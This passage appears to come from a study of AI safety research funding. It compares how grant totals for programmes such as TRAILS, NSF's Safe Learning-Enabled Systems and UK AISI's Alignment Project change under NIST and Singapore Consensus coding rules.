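**Coding the mixed centre fractionally.** The University of Maryland gives TRAILS three tasks, concerning the nature of trust, trustworthy technology and policy. If each task receives an equal share of the money, the technical one gets about $6.7 million. Counting $6.7 million instead of $20 million reduces the upper figure to about $20 million for both Singapore editions and the International AI Safety Report. The all-seven total does not change, because policy research can also serve NIST's characteristics. Counting only the technical third would reduce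 that total to $21.7 million.

Later spending is a partial check on the equal split. Ventsias (2026) reports that TRAILS awarded just over $515,000 to five new projects in August 2026, in grants of $40,000 to $160,000. Their aims include making autonomous drones safer, measuring how people express trust in AI and helping local governments with AI policy. The drone work would qualify under NIST's safe-only reading, although the institute's abstract does not.

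If one of the five grants went to drone safety, that topic received between 8% and 31% of the round. Applying those shares to TRAILS's full $20 million would add $1.6 million to $6.2 million to the safe-only total, which is currently $0.9 million. Fractional coding can therefore raise a total as well as lower it. But the round is less than 3% of the $20 million, so it is weak evidence of how TRAILS spends the rest.

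**Counting the "cannot tell" awards.** The International AI Safety Report gives the lowest total of the six when the "cannot tell" awards are left out. Including them makes its total 36 times that of NIST's safe-only reading and equal to the totals for both Singapore editions. These three totals match because the three documents definitely exclude only the fairness pair and the train project.

The doubtful awards make up 93% of the money under the International AI Safety Report, 67% under the 2026 Singapore Consensus and 59% under the 2025 edition. An analyst who published only the lower or upper figure would hide most of the uncertainty. Fuller descriptions from three grant holders (TRAILS, NDIF and ADIX) could resolve nearly all of it.

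**Requiring a general-purpose model.** Augusta's award and ADIX both depend on the argument that their methods would carry over to general-purpose models. If a coder rejected that argument, the total for the 2025 Singapore Consensus, counting only matches, would fall from $12.9 million to $9.6 million. The total for the 2026 edition would also be $9.6 million, so the two totals would no longer differ.

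### Whose money the totals include

Some of these sums include private money. NSF explains in its *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* that its listed budgets leave out Amazon's contribution. The university's figure of $1.6 million for the two projects includes it, so an analyst using NSF's records would get a smaller total.

Augusta's award comes from a partnership between NSF and Open Philanthropy, a private grant-making organisation. FLTest belongs to a privacy programme whose first $10.4 million, shared among ten teams, came from NSF, other federal agencies and companies such as Intel. Anyone measuring public spending should subtract the private money where the funder publishes the amount, and otherwise describe the total as spending through public programmes.

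### Whole programmes as a check on the sample

The choice of awards matters at least as much as the choice of document. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced the first grants from its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as people intend, in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The fund has £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI caps each grant at £1 million, and the average is about £450,000, but the totals above exclude these grants because the announcement does not give individual amounts.

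At the assumed exchange rate, the fund is worth $35.1 million, almost the same as all ten awards in the sample combined. If every project it supports matched the 2026 Singapore Consensus, including them would raise the lower total under that document from $9.9 million to about $45 million. The safe-only total under NIST might hardly change.

The three projects that UK AISI describes show why:

- LawZero, a non-profit organisation, is developing an AI system whose reasoning people can inspect and which has as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of deception. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* specifically calls for non-agentic AI as a safeguard on agents. The match is less independent than it looks, since LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, is on the Singapore steering committee.
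- Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying how rules, incentives and an AI system's memory affect its behaviour. This fits the 2026 section on institutions for AI agents. The project is also meant to help policymakers, but its product is a set of tools for governing AI behaviour rather than an assessment of laws.
- Physicists at Stanford are trying to make the results of training more predictable. They will also test whether their method trains models faster and improves performance. The project passes the Singapore work test because its long-term goal is to steer models towards safer behaviour.

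None of these descriptions mentions the kind of danger NIST describes. A literal safe-only reading therefore excludes all three grants, although the funder chose them to help keep powerful AI under control. This is a serious weakness of that reading as a measure of AI safety research.

Projects in the same programme can differ widely, so coding a whole programme by its name is quicker but less accurate. NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects in the first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, the programme behind Augusta's award. Only two of the project summaries are clearly about generative AI, while others concern power grids, home robots and self-driving cars. One of the two generative AI projects is also meant to prevent bias and discrimination, so even a programme with "safe" in its name funds some fairness research. If all 11 projects received equal amounts, a strict system test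 would count about $2 million of the $10.9 million, while coding by programme name would count all of it.

The 13 fairness awards that NSF announced in 2022, worth up to $9.5 million, are also mixed. One is for an interpretable system to help care for critically ill patients, which could count under the safe-only reading of NIST if the abstract lists preventing medical harm as an aim. Another concerns fair auctions, pricing and marketing, and would probably count only under the all-seven reading.

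British programmes raise similar problems. UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched* describes a £33 million programme with six research groups, on functionality, governance and regulation, resilience, trust, verifiability and security. The programme covers autonomous systems ranging from software to robots, so a coder cannot tell from its name whether a project concerns general-purpose AI. Horizon's *Nottingham experts join drive to establish Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub* reports that a further group, the central hub, receives £12 million of the £33 million. As with TRAILS, the choice of code for this one grant could change a total considerably.

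The verifiability group alone has £3 million. University of York's *Trustworthy Autonomous System* describes York's part in it as defining notations for verifying "a variety of properties". Under the technical reading of NIST, the group's funding would count as "valid and reliable", which would raise the lower NIST total from $1.3 million to $5.2 million. The 2026 Singapore Consensus requires the property to concern safety, so the group is coded "cannot tell" under that document.

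Smaller grants can be just as hard to classify. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 awards of up to £200,000 for protecting infrastructure and public institutions from AI-related risks. The awards include a project on safe AI in high-hazard environments and one on AI agents in judicial decisions. The first project's title suggests it fits NIST's "safe", but its systems could be narrow rather than general-purpose. The second probably concerns general-purpose AI, but a wrongful judgment is not necessarily unsafe in NIST's terms.
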